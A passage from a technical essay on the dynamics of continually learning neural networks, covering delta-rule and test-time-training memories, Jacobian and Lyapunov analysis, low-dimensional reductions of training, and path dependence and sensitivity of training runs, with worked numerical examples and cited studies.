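The update uses the old matrix only after multiplying it by the factor $I-b\,kk^{\mathsf T}$. If $k$ has length 1, this factor scales $k$ by $1-b$ and leaves any vector perpendicular to $k$ unchanged. The factor therefore has one eigenvalue of $1-b$, and all the others are 1.

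This makes the Jacobian of the whole layer easy to write down. Nazari and Rusch (2026) point out in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* that each row of $S$ is a separate linear system and that all the rows share the same factor. An analyst can find all the eigenvalues of the full Jacobian from $k$ and $b$ alone. For a head of width 128, there are 16,384 eigenvalues, of which 128 equal $1-b$ and 16,256 equal 1.

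Storing a new value erases a fraction $b$ of what $S$ held along the new key and leaves what it held in perpendicular directions unchanged. Nothing in $S$ decays with time alone, so a rounding error stays there until a later key overlaps with it.

For $b$ between 0 and 2, every eigenvalue of the factor lies between −1 and 1. The factor is also symmetric, so it cannot lengthen any vector, and neither can a product of such factors. A disturbance to $S$ therefore cannot grow, even though the factor changes at every token. This rules out the failure of Mareels's controller, which diverged while switching between two snapshots that were each stable.

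The guarantee depends on the length of the key. In general the special eigenvalue is $1-b\lVert k\rVert^2$, which is −3 for $b=1$ and a key of length 2. Irie and Gershman warn that how keys are treated directly affects stability under the delta rule, and recommend scaling each key to length 1.

A plain DeltaNet layer is not contracting at any single step, because many eigenvalues of its transition matrix equal 1. If two copies start with different matrices and receive the same inputs, the difference disappears only if the keys eventually cover every direction. Adaptive controllers need persistently exciting inputs for much the same reason.

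Gated DeltaNet adds a decay factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which the slow weights also compute for each token. *STEPQuant* (2026) gives a form in which the layer shrinks $S$ before applying the delta rule, so the eigenvalues become $\alpha$ and $\alpha(1-b)$. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.99, the difference between the two copies at least halves every 69 tokens. The layer is then contracting, and anything stored in $S$ fades unless later tokens refresh it. Gated DeltaNet does better than DeltaNet at language modelling, but Irie and Gershman mention unpublished experiments in which the decay hurt performance in some games.

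Values of $b$ above 1 are also useful, for example when a layer has to track whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. If every 1 produces the same key with $b=2$ and $v=0$, the stored number changes sign each time and keeps its size. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) attributes this ability to the negative eigenvalue, citing earlier work by Grazzi and colleagues. Layers whose only change to the old matrix is decay fail at this task. DeltaProduct makes more such computations possible by applying the delta rule several times per token. According to *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026), a higher-rank update of this sort can reduce a model's throughput by about half.

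These results apply to one layer with given inputs. In a model with many layers, a disturbance to one matrix changes the keys and values that the layers above compute, and it may grow on its way up. The disturbance can't return to the layer where it began while the model processes a given text. But when the model generates text, its output becomes its next input, so a changed word can affect every layer.

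Even so, these layers are much easier to analyse than an ordinary network that keeps learning. The Jacobian is exact and small. The slow weights were also trained with the learning rule running, so values of $k$, $b$ and $\alpha$ recorded on ordinary text should be typical of the layer in use. There is less reason to expect recorded values to be typical for a language model that someone keeps updating after release, because developers don't usually train language models to work well while their weights change.

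### Two overlapping keys

Let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be keys of length 1 with a dot product of 0.6, let the values be single numbers, and let $b=1$. Start with an empty memory. Storing 1 under $k_1$ gives $S=k_1^{\mathsf T}$. Storing 0 under $k_2$ then gives

$$S = k_1^{\mathsf T}(I-k_2k_2^{\mathsf T}) = k_1^{\mathsf T} - 0.6\,k_2^{\mathsf T}$$

Reading $k_1$ now returns $1-0.6\times0.6=0.64$, so storing the second item has partly overwritten the first. In the opposite order, storing 0 in an empty memory changes nothing, and storing 1 under $k_1$ gives $S=k_1^{\mathsf T}$ again, so reading $k_1$ returns 1.

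| Order of storage | Reading $k_1$ (correct value 1) | Reading $k_2$ (correct value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 under $k_1$, then 0 under $k_2$ | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0 under $k_2$, then 1 under $k_1$ | 1 | 0.6 |

The most recent item is always exact, and the older one is less accurate. The additive rule is never path-dependent. It returns 1 and 0.6 in both orders because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, but it cannot correct the second reading.

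The order would not matter if the keys were perpendicular, but a head of width 128 has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular keys, so some keys must overlap in a longer text. Repetition helps, because if the layer sees both pairs again in the first order, reading $k_1$ returns 0.87, and after a third pass it returns 0.95. A model that reads a document once doesn't get these extra passes. Ordinary training often includes them, though it also has order effects.

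### Memories that are themselves networks

*Test-time training* layers generalise the delta rule. They replace the matrix with a small model $f_W$, whose weights $W$ are the memory, and take a gradient step on $\tfrac12\lVert f_W(k)-v\rVert^2$ at each token. If $f_W$ is a single matrix, this is the delta rule. TTT-MLP uses a two-layer network with a residual connection and a normalisation step, which stabilise the updates according to *METTA* (2026). *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) explains that this kind of memory can adapt the features it uses for reading and writing, whereas a single matrix can adapt only what it returns for given features.

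In exchange, the analyst loses a Jacobian that doesn't depend on what the memory contains. The smallest example is a memory that multiplies its input first by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. Suppose $k=1$, $v=1$ and the step size is 0.5. The weights (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both return exactly 1, so the gradient is zero and neither memory changes. The eigenvalues at such a point are 1 and

$$1 - 0.5\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

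The second of these is 0 for the weights (1, 1) and about −7 for the weights (4, 0.25). A small error disappears in one step in the first memory and grows about sevenfold in the other. The two memories return the same output for every query, so an analyst would have to know which weights the earlier tokens had produced to tell which will happen. Under the delta rule, the factor would be 0.5 in both cases.

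Under the delta rule, for given inputs to the layer, a passage changes the matrix from $S$ to exactly $SP+Q$, where $P$ and $Q$ depend on the passage but not on $S$. An analyst can therefore calculate $P$ and $Q$ once and use them to find the passage's effect on any starting matrix. With a nonlinear memory, the analyst has to run the passage again for each starting state.

Engineers care about the same property because it lets a GPU process many tokens in parallel. With a nonlinear memory, each gradient depends on the weights that the previous token produced. TTT-MLP avoids this dependence within a block of text by calculating every gradient from the weights at the start of the block, so the gradients leave out any changes made since then. If the two pairs in the example above fell into one block, a blockwise delta rule would calculate both gradients from the empty memory, and the readings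 would be 1 and 0.6 in either order. Block size therefore affects how much token order matters. It also affects the state, because partway through a block the layer must keep both the starting weights and the changes so far.

Loo and colleagues replace the blocks with a procedure that guesses all the gradients at once. It calculates the weights that these gradients would produce, uses those weights to calculate better gradients, and repeats. The exact token-by-token result is a fixed point, and they prove that a two-layer variant converges to it under certain contraction conditions. At a context of about 4,000 tokens, two rounds were as accurate as TTT-MLP's blocks and ran 32 times faster. A complete model with 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times faster.

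At 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, their models predicted text better than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 (a linear design with decay but no delta rule) and were better at recalling facts from a document. They were competitive with transformers of the same size. The layer is harder to describe with a single map $F$, though, because it uses a limited number of rounds while it reads a prompt but the exact update while it generates text. The same token can therefore lead to slightly different weights depending on whether the model read it or wrote it, so a closure test has to replay each token in its original mode.

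Other recent designs change the learning problem or the method of solving it. Titans adds momentum, and LaCT uses blocks of thousands of tokens. MesaNet calculates the best memory for a given objective instead of taking a single gradient step. *DeltaTTT* (2026) optimises a nonlinear memory one layer at a time. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses no keys or values and updates weights by gradient descent on the model's error in predicting the next token, which is very close to continuing ordinary training during use. The self-referential matrix described earlier is the most extreme of these designs because it changes itself.

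In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) report several phenomena that contradict the view that these layers work by memorising pairs. They show that a broad class of test-time training layers can be rewritten as a form of linear attention with learned components. This doesn't necessarily restore the simple Jacobian. In Loo and colleagues' equations, for example, the fast weights also follow a linear recurrence once the gradients are given, but the gradients depend on the weights. Liu and colleagues' result is a reason not to read too much into the inner loss, because an update may be a gradient step on that loss even if reducing it isn't what makes the layer useful.

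### What researchers find in the matrices

Individual entries of $S$ are hard to interpret. Nazari and Rusch prove that rotating all keys and queries together changes the matrix but not the delta rule's outputs. The rotation doesn't change the singular values of $S$, which measure how strongly it responds along each of its principal directions. If only a few are large, the memory uses only a few directions.

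*State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the singular values of each linear-attention head's memory matrix while Qwen3-Next, a language model that combines linear and softmax attention, processed text. For each head, the paper counted the singular values larger than one ten-thousandth of the largest. The heads fell into two groups of roughly equal size, one where the count stayed near zero and one where it rose quickly towards the maximum of 128. Each head stayed in the same group across ordinary prose, computer code and mathematical papers. When the heads of a layer were ranked by this count early and late in a text, the two rankings had a correlation above 0.9 in most layers. A clean split into two equal groups would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.75, even if the order inside each group were random. Endlessly repeated input broke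 the pattern, and the counts fell and oscillated with the repetition.

So the constant slow weights seem to determine how many directions each head uses, even though the contents of $S$ change with every token. Sun and colleagues removed each group of heads in turn to find out which ones matter. The last column below is for a test in which the model has to find one planted fact in a long text.

| Model and heads removed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Finding a planted fact |
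|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, none | 75.0% | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| Instruct, high-rank | 68.8% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Instruct, low-rank | 25.0% | 75.0% | 46.9% |
| Thinking, none | 78.1% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Thinking, high-rank | 65.6% | 90.6% | 62.5% |
| Thinking, low-rank | 25.0% | 75.0% | 43.8% |

Removing the low-rank heads did far more damage than removing the high-rank heads. Sun and colleagues conclude that the high-rank heads are largely redundant and that removing the most saturated heads can save 38.9% of the state's memory. The evidence for redundancy is weaker than the evidence that low-rank heads matter. Every score is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests about 32 questions per test, so the drop from 93.8% to 90.6% may be a single question. The Thinking model lost more than a quarter of the planted facts when the high-rank heads were removed. The theory also fits Qwen3-Next poorly, because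 the proofs that a head's role persists assume the additive rule, whereas Qwen3-Next uses a gated delta rule.

Nazari and Rusch, by contrast, describe the matrices of trained models as generally low-rank. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how rank is measured. Nazari and Rusch divide the sum of the squared singular values by the square of the largest. If one singular value is 1 and the other 127 are 0.01, Sun and colleagues would count 128 directions, while Nazari and Rusch's measure gives 1.01. An analyst who reports the rank of a changing matrix needs to say which measure they used.

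Nazari and Rusch then tested how much of the matrix a model needs. They removed half of the key channels from a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, which halves $S$, and briefly retrained it. Average accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell from 59.4% to 58.0% when they chose the channels with their own method, and to 57.8% when they chose them at random. The damage to the memory was much larger than these averages suggest, as the share of planted facts that the model found in texts of about 4,000 tokens fell from 81.3% to 61.9%.

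Qwen3.5 9B found every planted fact both before and after the same cut. Nazari and Rusch suggest that its softmax attention layers preserve exact access to earlier text. Those layers can't be the whole explanation for hybrid models in general, because Qwen3-Next also has them and still lost about half of its retrieval when its low-rank heads were removed. Both results would make sense if a hybrid model needs certain linear heads but only a few directions in each.

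## Reducing a state with billions of dimensions

Between updates, with no conversation in progress, the 8-billion-weight model has a joint state of 24 billion numbers. Its Jacobian has about $5.8\times10^{20}$ entries, which would fill more than two billion one-terabyte drives at four bytes each.

Searching for fixed points is also impractical in a state this large. In small recurrent networks, researchers start from many different states, adjust each one until $\lVert F(s)-s\rVert$ is as small as possible, and write out the Jacobian wherever that norm reaches zero. Here every evaluation of $F$ is a full training step, and no practical number of starting states would cover the space. Adam's update counter also rises by one at every step, so the complete state never repeats and, strictly speaking, has no fixed points.

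Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, differentiated through the whole training run of a network with 4,810 weights that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The network was small enough for them to compute the full matrix, whose 23 million entries describe how each final weight depends on each initial weight. About 3,000 of its 4,810 singular values were extremely close to 1, so a small disturbance in any of those directions came through training almost unchanged. Training magnified disturbances along roughly 500 other directions and shrank them along roughly 750. If most directions of a learner are this inactive, a much smaller set of variables might describe it.

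### Computing without the matrix

Many questions about stability need only the product of the Jacobian and a vector. For a direction $v$ and a small number $\epsilon$,

$$Jv \approx \frac{F(s+\epsilon v,\,u) - F(s,\,u)}{\epsilon}$$

so two training steps on the same data, one of them from a slightly displaced state, are enough. The displacement must be large enough to stand out from rounding error. Automatic differentiation, the technique that already computes the gradients, gives the product without this approximation at a similar cost.

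To find the largest eigenvalue, an analyst multiplies a random vector by $J$, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The vector gradually aligns with the direction that grows fastest. If the two largest eigenvalues are 1.2 and 1.0, about 25 rounds reduce the part of the vector in other directions to 1%. If they are 1.2 and 1.19, it takes about 550 rounds.

To compute the largest Lyapunov exponents, the analyst takes a few such vectors and multiplies each by the Jacobian of every step of the run in turn. The vectors would all turn towards the fastest-growing direction if the analyst didn't repeatedly make them perpendicular again. Their average growth rates are the exponents.

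| Calculation | Numbers to store, besides the state | Size at four bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Full Jacobian | $5.8\times10^{20}$ | 2.3 billion terabytes |
| One Jacobian-vector product | 24 billion | 96 gigabytes |
| Ten largest Lyapunov exponents | 240 billion | 0.96 terabytes |

Even one eigenvalue can be informative. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the Jacobian is $I-\eta H$, where $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The update is unstable if the largest eigenvalue of $H$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) trained a small network with $\eta=0.1$, which puts this limit at 20. The largest eigenvalue rose to about 20 and stayed there, behaviour that other researchers had already named the edge of stability. The loss kept falling because nonlinear effects that the Jacobian leaves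 out hold the weights back when they start to diverge. An eigenvalue at the limit therefore doesn't by itself show that a learner is failing.

The analyst also can't tell from these calculations what an unstable direction means. The direction is a list of 24 billion numbers, and to interpret it the analyst has to move the state along it and test how the model's behaviour changes.

### The dispute over small subspaces

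Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, seemed to show that very few variables could describe training. The Hessian of an image classifier has a few large eigenvalues, about as many as there are classes, and many small ones. Early in training, the gradient moved almost entirely into the *dominant subspace*, the span of the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. In one network with about 90,000 weights and ten classes, ten directions therefore held nearly all of the gradient. The dominant subspace changed little over long periods of training, while the subspace spanned by the next ten eigenvectors changed quickly.

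To check more cases cheaply, they measured how closely the gradient $g$ and the product $Hg$ point the same way:

$$\frac{g^{\mathsf T}Hg}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert Hg\rVert}$$

They estimate that a random vector in the dominant subspace scores about 0.87, and one from the whole weight space scores close to zero. Their networks averaged between 0.86 and 0.99.

Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen mostly in this subspace, since a small step along the dominant part of the gradient should reduce the loss about as much as a step along the full gradient. Song and colleagues tested this on three small classifiers. They trained each one normally until the gradient lay almost entirely in the dominant subspace. When they then projected every later update onto that subspace, the loss stopped falling. When they instead kept only the small part of each update outside the subspace, training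 continued as well as before. The networks still had plenty to learn when the projection began, since one was only about 53% accurate on its training images.

A loss with two weights, which Song and colleagues use as a model, shows how this can happen:

$$L = \tfrac12\,(1000x^2 + y^2)$$

Each step randomly adds $100xy$ to the loss $L$ or subtracts it, which imitates the noise of training on small batches. The learning rate is 0.0001. At $x=0.01$ and $y=0.5$, the gradient of $L$ is (10, 0.5), so 99.75% of its squared length lies along $x$. If only $x$ may move, one step takes it to 0.004 or 0.014 with equal probability. The average of $x^2$ rises from 0.000100 to 0.000106, so the expected loss goes up. If $y$ may move, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.18 over 10,000 steps, whereas $x$ only jitters around zero.

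In the real networks too, the alignment disappeared as soon as Song and colleagues switched to noise-free gradients from the whole training set. At high learning rates, though, it appears even without noise, because the weights oscillate in the steep directions. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, have since proved that the two-weight example is typical of quadratic losses. If the steep directions are steep enough compared with the flat ones, then for a range of learning rates, updates in the steep directions raise the expected loss and updates in the flat directions lower it. The loss of a real network isn't quadratic, so the proof supports the explanation but doesn't establish it for large models.

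The case for the dominant subspace is even weaker when a model is trained with Adam. Song and colleagues measured how far Adam moved the weights of a small transformer per unit of gradient. The average was 0.0004 in the dominant subspace and 2.66 outside it.

Research on language models has confirmed part of the 2018 result. GaLore, a memory-saving method, keeps only the strongest directions of each weight matrix's gradient, often 128 of them, and recomputes them at intervals. Its designers assumed these directions drift slowly. Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, split a single batch in two and computed 128 directions from each half. The distance between the two sets was 0.725 of the maximum possible, almost as large as the 0.742 between sets computed a full interval apart. Only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible. The same pattern appeared in models with 70 million to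 6.9 billion parameters.

The strongest few directions, at most about 20, held half of the gradient's squared size, which agrees with Gur-Ari and colleagues. Outside the reproducible core, no set of directions was stable enough to track. Averaging 64 gradients reduces pure noise eightfold, but it reduced the weak directions only about 2.5- to 4-fold, which suggests that they are mostly real signal spread over very many dimensions. GaLore still trains models well because any fresh set of directions captures a similar share of the gradient. The success of a low-rank method therefore doesn't show that the learner has a small set of lasting variables.

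Thomas also shows that a reduction has to include the optimiser's memory. When GaLore changes its directions, it can convert Adam's average gradient exactly to the new coordinates, but not the average of the squared gradients, because squaring loses the relations between coordinates. In tests with a billion-parameter model, an optimiser that converted the first average exactly and the second approximately reached a perplexity of 18.7 (lower is better). The best version of GaLore that converted neither reached 19.3. The first optimiser also corrected for the discarded part of the gradient, so the conversion may not account for the whole difference.

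The term "bulk" has two meanings here. Song and colleagues use it for everything outside the dominant subspace, and training works well there. Belrose and Scherlis use it for the directions that training leaves unchanged, and training confined to those directions makes no progress.

### Similar paths in prediction space

Some researchers have described networks with fewer variables by analysing their predictions instead of their weights. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations, with different architectures, sizes, optimisers and starting weights. They saved 151,407 models during training and recorded the probabilities each assigned to the ten possible labels for each of 50,000 training images. These probabilities place every model in the same 450,000-dimensional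 space, however many weights it has.

They then measured the distance between every pair of models and looked for a few coordinates that preserved those distances. Three coordinates captured 76% of the distance structure and fifty captured 98%. On test images the figures were 63% and 95%. Architecture affected a network's path most, followed by the optimiser, while batch size and learning rate had little effect. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster.

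These coordinates are calculated from predictions, so they describe behaviour directly, but two learners with the same predictions can change differently as they keep learning. For example, the coordinates would put the two-weight memories of the previous section at the same point, although those memories respond very differently to a small error.

Mao and colleagues have some evidence that this matters little for their classifiers. They first trained some networks on random labels, which put them in a very different part of the space. When trained on the correct labels, these networks soon joined the usual path. That is a good sign for this task, but it doesn't test whether three coordinates predict their own next values.

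*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses linear models to argue that the low dimensionality comes from the task rather than a lack of flexibility in the networks. Belrose and Scherlis likewise found that the unchanged directions depended strongly on the data. Shuffling the labels made little difference, but almost none of these directions remained when white noise replaced the digits. The old coordinates may therefore no longer describe a learner well after it trains on new kinds of data, so an analyst should check them again whenever the data change.

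### Stages and spectra

Other methods use a few numbers to summarise how a learner changes. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) divides training runs into stages by fitting a *hidden Markov model* to metrics calculated from the weights. This model assumes that the learner is always in one of a few hidden stages, each with its own typical range of metrics and constant probabilities of moving to each of the others. Analysts can then compare runs by the stages they pass through.

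Fitting such a model directly to the weights is not feasible, because the number of quantities to estimate grows with the square of the number of weights. For 8 billion weights, that number is on the order of $10^{19}$ or more. The model therefore has to be fitted to metrics instead, and the results depend heavily on which metrics are chosen.

The constant probabilities are a strong assumption, because they imply that a learner that has spent a thousand steps in a stage is no more likely to leave it at the next step than one that has just arrived. España and Praly's controller breaks this assumption, because its gain drifts for hundreds of steps before each burst. A model with one quiet stage and one burst stage would treat a burst as equally likely at every quiet step. Adding the gain to the model, or using several quiet stages in a row, would help.

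*Koopman methods* handle nonlinear behaviour by adding variables until the equations become linear. Take

$$x' = 0.9x, \qquad y' = 0.5y + x^2$$

With a third variable $q=x^2$, the system becomes $x'=0.9x$, $y'=0.5y+q$ and $q'=0.81q$. All three equations are linear, and their matrix has eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. Most systems need infinitely many extra variables, so analysts choose a finite number and fit a matrix to recorded data.

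In *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023) use these eigenvalues to decide whether two training processes are equivalent, meaning that a continuous, reversible change of coordinates turns one into the other. If both processes are settling at a stable fixed point, they are equivalent exactly when their Koopman eigenvalues match.

The researchers began with two optimisation methods already known to be equivalent. To test whether two sets of eigenvalues differed, they pooled them and repeatedly split them at random into two new sets. For the equivalent methods, the new sets were at least as far apart as the original ones 25% of the time, so the test found no significant difference. For a third method, which is not equivalent to the other two, the figure was 0%.

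Redman and colleagues then used the method to study *grokking*, a long delay between fitting the training data and performing well on new data. They compared transformers that grok with transformers whose weights they had constrained to prevent it. In the first 100 training steps, the two groups had almost the same test loss. But the transformers that would later grok had a pair of eigenvalues with magnitude above 1, a sign of instability, while the corresponding pair in the constrained ones lay at about 1.

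Other comparisons were less clear. In a test of narrow and wide networks, 55% of the random divisions were at least as far apart as the real ones, so by this measure the difference could be due to chance. The theory also excludes chaos, which Redman and colleagues argue useful training probably avoids. That may be true of ordinary training, but Clark and Abbott's networks show that analysts shouldn't assume it for every model that keeps learning.

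Matching eigenvalues also don't show what a network has learned. Suppose we train two copies of a classifier on the same pictures, but for one copy we swap the labels "cat" and "dog" and the starting weights of the two corresponding output units. The two runs are then equivalent at every step and have the same eigenvalues, but the copy with swapped labels learns to label cats as dogs and dogs as cats.

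### A network that reduces to two variables

Sometimes we can derive the reduced equations instead of fitting them. Clark and Abbott did this, but their $2N$ reduction still leaves two variables for every neuron. *Dynamically Learning to Integrate in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues, 2025) reduces the training of a whole network to two variables.

Their network is linear and receives white noise. It has to learn a fading memory of this input, with older values decaying at a rate $c_\star$. With 250 neurons, it has 62,500 recurrent weights and 500 more for input and output. If the initial weights are small, training first lines up the input and output weights, and a single eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix then separates from the rest. From then on, two numbers describe training well: the decay rate $c$ of the network's memory and the size $u$ of the input and output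 weights. With $s$ for training time,

$$\frac{dc}{ds} = u^2\left(\frac{u^2}{2c^2} - \frac{2}{(c+c_\star)^2}\right), \qquad \frac{du}{ds} = -u\left(\frac{u^2}{c} - \frac{2}{c+c_\star}\right)$$

No other weights appear on the right-hand side, so the description is closed. Training stops at $c=c_\star$ and $u=1$, where the memory is exactly right. For $c_\star=0.2$, the Jacobian at that point is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -62.5 & 25\\ 12.5 & -10\end{pmatrix}$$

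and its eigenvalues are about −68 and −4.6. Both are negative, so the solution is stable. The full network's learning curves closely match these equations.

The reduction fails if the initial weights are too large, because the network already contains many different decay rates and learns to mix them without any eigenvalue visibly moving. In the experiments, this happened when the spread of the initial weights exceeded about $1-c_\star$. The reduction needs six variables instead of two when the network learns an oscillating memory. Bordelon and colleagues started that network with two eigenvalues already separate from the rest. Nobody has derived equations like these for a large language model, but the example shows what a successful reduction looks like.

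### Testing a reduction

Let $R$ be the function that calculates the reduced variables $z$ from the full state, so that $z=R(s)$. The reduction is a closed description if there is a map $G$ with

$$R\big(F(s,u)\big) = G\big(R(s),\,u\big)$$

for every state that the learner can reach. This is the part of Spivak's criterion that concerns updates. Since no large model is likely to meet the condition exactly, the analyst has to measure the error.

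One way to test $z$ is to fit $G$ to some training runs and use it on others, feeding each prediction back in to make the next. Slow variables are easy to predict one step ahead, so $G$ should do clearly better than predicting that $z$ stays the same. If adding earlier values of $z$ improves the predictions, the present value probably leaves something out. The analyst also has to predict the behaviour of interest from $z$, on data not used to choose the variables.

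An intervention is a stronger test. The analyst changes the full state without changing $z$, then runs the original and the altered copy on identical data. If their values of $z$ diverge by more than rounding error can explain, the description isn't closed. Song and colleagues intervened in a similar way and found that the largest part of the gradient was not needed. They could not have learned this by only watching the gradient.

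Variance is a poor guide to which variables to keep. Suppose one direction of the state has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 0.01. A method that ranks directions by variance keeps the first, which accounts for 99.99% of the total. But if the model refuses a request whenever the second coordinate is positive, and the two coordinates are independent, the first contains no information about refusals.

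Variation along a discarded direction can also start small and become large. If the discarded coordinate grows by 5% per step, its standard deviation is still below 0.03 after 20 steps, and the reduced description may pass a 20-step test. After 100 steps it is about 1.3, which is larger than the standard deviation along the direction the summary kept. The test should therefore cover as many steps as the analyst intends to predict.

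It makes more sense to choose directions by how fast they grow and how much they affect behaviour. The vectors used to calculate Lyapunov exponents identify the fast-growing directions. The gradient of a behavioural score with respect to the state identifies those with an immediate effect on behaviour, and takes about as much compute as an ordinary training gradient. For linear systems, control engineers use similar criteria in *balanced truncation*, which keeps the directions that respond strongly to inputs and show up clearly in outputs.

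The choice of test data can still hide a mistake. When Belrose and Scherlis moved the trained weights along directions that training had left unchanged, the network's predictions on ordinary test digits barely changed. On white noise and on digits with inverted colours, moving the weights along these directions affected the predictions about as much as moving them along the others. A reduction that dropped these directions would therefore pass a test on ordinary digits but fail on inverted ones.

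## Measuring how much the order of experience matters

Predicting a learner's next state from a closed description requires knowing its present state. For a learner that has run for months, that state depends on everything it has experienced. The learner's weights, and therefore its later behaviour, depend on the order and details of those experiences, a property called *path dependence*.

Two learners with the same $F$, the same joint state and the same future inputs will have the same future, whatever their histories. But a fixed system can still be path dependent, because the past determines which joint state a learner reaches. The adaptive gain that settled at different values from different starting points was part of a fixed system, as was the delta-rule memory whose readings depended on the order of storage. Putting the weights into the state lets us save the result of a history, but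 to find out where another history would have led, we generally still have to run $F$ through it.

### Two examples in two orders

A linear predictor with two weights shows where the dependence comes from. Its prediction for an input $x$ is $w\cdot x$, and it takes gradient steps on half the squared error:

$$w' = w - \eta\,(w\cdot x - y)\,x$$

Here $y$ is the target and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which we set to 0.5. The weights start at (0, 0). Example A has input (1, 0) and target 1, and example B has input (1, 1) and target 0.

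| Order | Weights after one example | Weights after both | Prediction for A (target 1) | Prediction for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.25 | 0 |
| B, then A | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When B comes first, it changes nothing, because the prediction for it is already 0. After A, that prediction is 0.5, so B moves both weights. The two updates do not *commute*, meaning that swapping them changes the result. The general reason, given in *The Order Is The Message* (2026), is that each update shifts the point at which the learner computes its next gradient.

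We can't recover the learner's history from its final weights either. A learner trained only on A would also be at (0.5, 0), so those weights don't show whether it was ever trained on B.

We can calculate the size of the order effect. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gradients at the starting weights and $H_A$ and $H_B$ for the Hessians. A step on A moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$, and this changes the gradient for B by $-\eta H_Bg_A$. Doing the same for the other order and subtracting gives

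$$w_{AB} - w_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_Bg_A - H_Ag_B)$$

The formula is exact for this predictor and gives (−0.25, −0.25). *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) proves that, for two gradient steps on general smooth losses, the leading term also grows with the square of the learning rate.

Slow learning removes the problem if the learner sees A and B thoroughly mixed. If it sees A for a month and then B for a month, smaller steps don't help much, because more of them fit into the month. In the example, if we shrink the steps and repeat each one in proportion, so that the learner still covers about the same distance on each task, the gap in each weight falls from 0.25 to about 0.12 but no further.

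If this learner alternates between A and B for many passes, both orders lead to the weights (1, −1), which fit both examples, and the gap shrinks by a quarter on each pass. *The Order Is The Message* points out that order doesn't affect the final solution when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the order can affect which solution the network reaches.

Momentum and Adam add another order effect because they spread each gradient's effect over the steps that follow. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that this generally makes the difference between orders proportional to the learning rate $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$ over a short stretch of training. With the usual decay of 0.9, after 16 steps the first gradient has had 81.5% of its effect and the last has had only 10%. For plain momentum,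 the remaining 90% of the last gradient's effect is still in the running average and reaches the weights later. Comparing weights alone therefore overstates the lasting effect of order. Discarding the running average when saving the model makes the difference permanent.

### Nearly identical training runs

The linear predictor doesn't amplify small differences, but networks with hidden layers often do. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image classifier twice with the same data order and the same random choices. The second run differed only in one starting weight, which they changed to the next number the computer can represent, a change of less than a billionth. After three passes through the data, one network was right 41% of the time and the other 31%. By the end, both were right about 90% of the time.

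Over 100 runs with one-bit changes, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.21 percentage points, but the networks were often right about different images. Pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 10.6% of the test images, where two classifiers that each get a tenth of the images wrong can disagree on at most a fifth. Shuffling the data also produced 10.6% disagreement, and redrawing every starting weight produced 10.7%. Linear models remained similar after a one-bit change, but a single hidden layer was enough to make networks diverge.

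In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested when in training a small disturbance can change which low-loss region a model ends in. They trained an image classifier to a chosen step, copied it, slightly disturbed one copy, and trained both on identical data with identical random choices. They then measured how far the loss rose along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. A large rise, called a *barrier*, means the two runs ended in separate low-loss regions.

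At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to create a barrier. When Kwok and colleagues waited until 0.5% of the way through training, the same disturbances produced much lower barriers. After the halfway point, only disturbances about a tenth as large as the initial weights had any effect. Neither the barrier nor the distance between the weights grew exponentially, so an analyst can't safely extrapolate from a growth rate measured early in a run.

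Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, found that the start of training had no special influence. When they kept their runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then let the random choices differ, final accuracy varied almost as much as before. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once, whereas Summers and Dinneen's runs kept receiving different random choices until the end. Deployed learners are more like Summers and Dinneen's runs, because two copies would keep meeting different users, so stability after one small disturbance doesn't show that the copies would stay alike.

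Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for language models in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. They treated the weights and Adam's two averages as one state, disturbed one of the three at a saved step, and then trained the disturbed and undisturbed copies on the same batches. In a model with 77 million weights, a weight disturbance of size $10^{-5}$ at step 2,000 changed the most likely next token in 35.7% of cases within 200 steps. It also changed 16.2% of the answers on multiple-choice tests, although the loss hardly moved. Disturbing either of Adam's averages had similar effects on average, which is further evidence that the weights aren't the complete state.

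| Experiment | Disturbance | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
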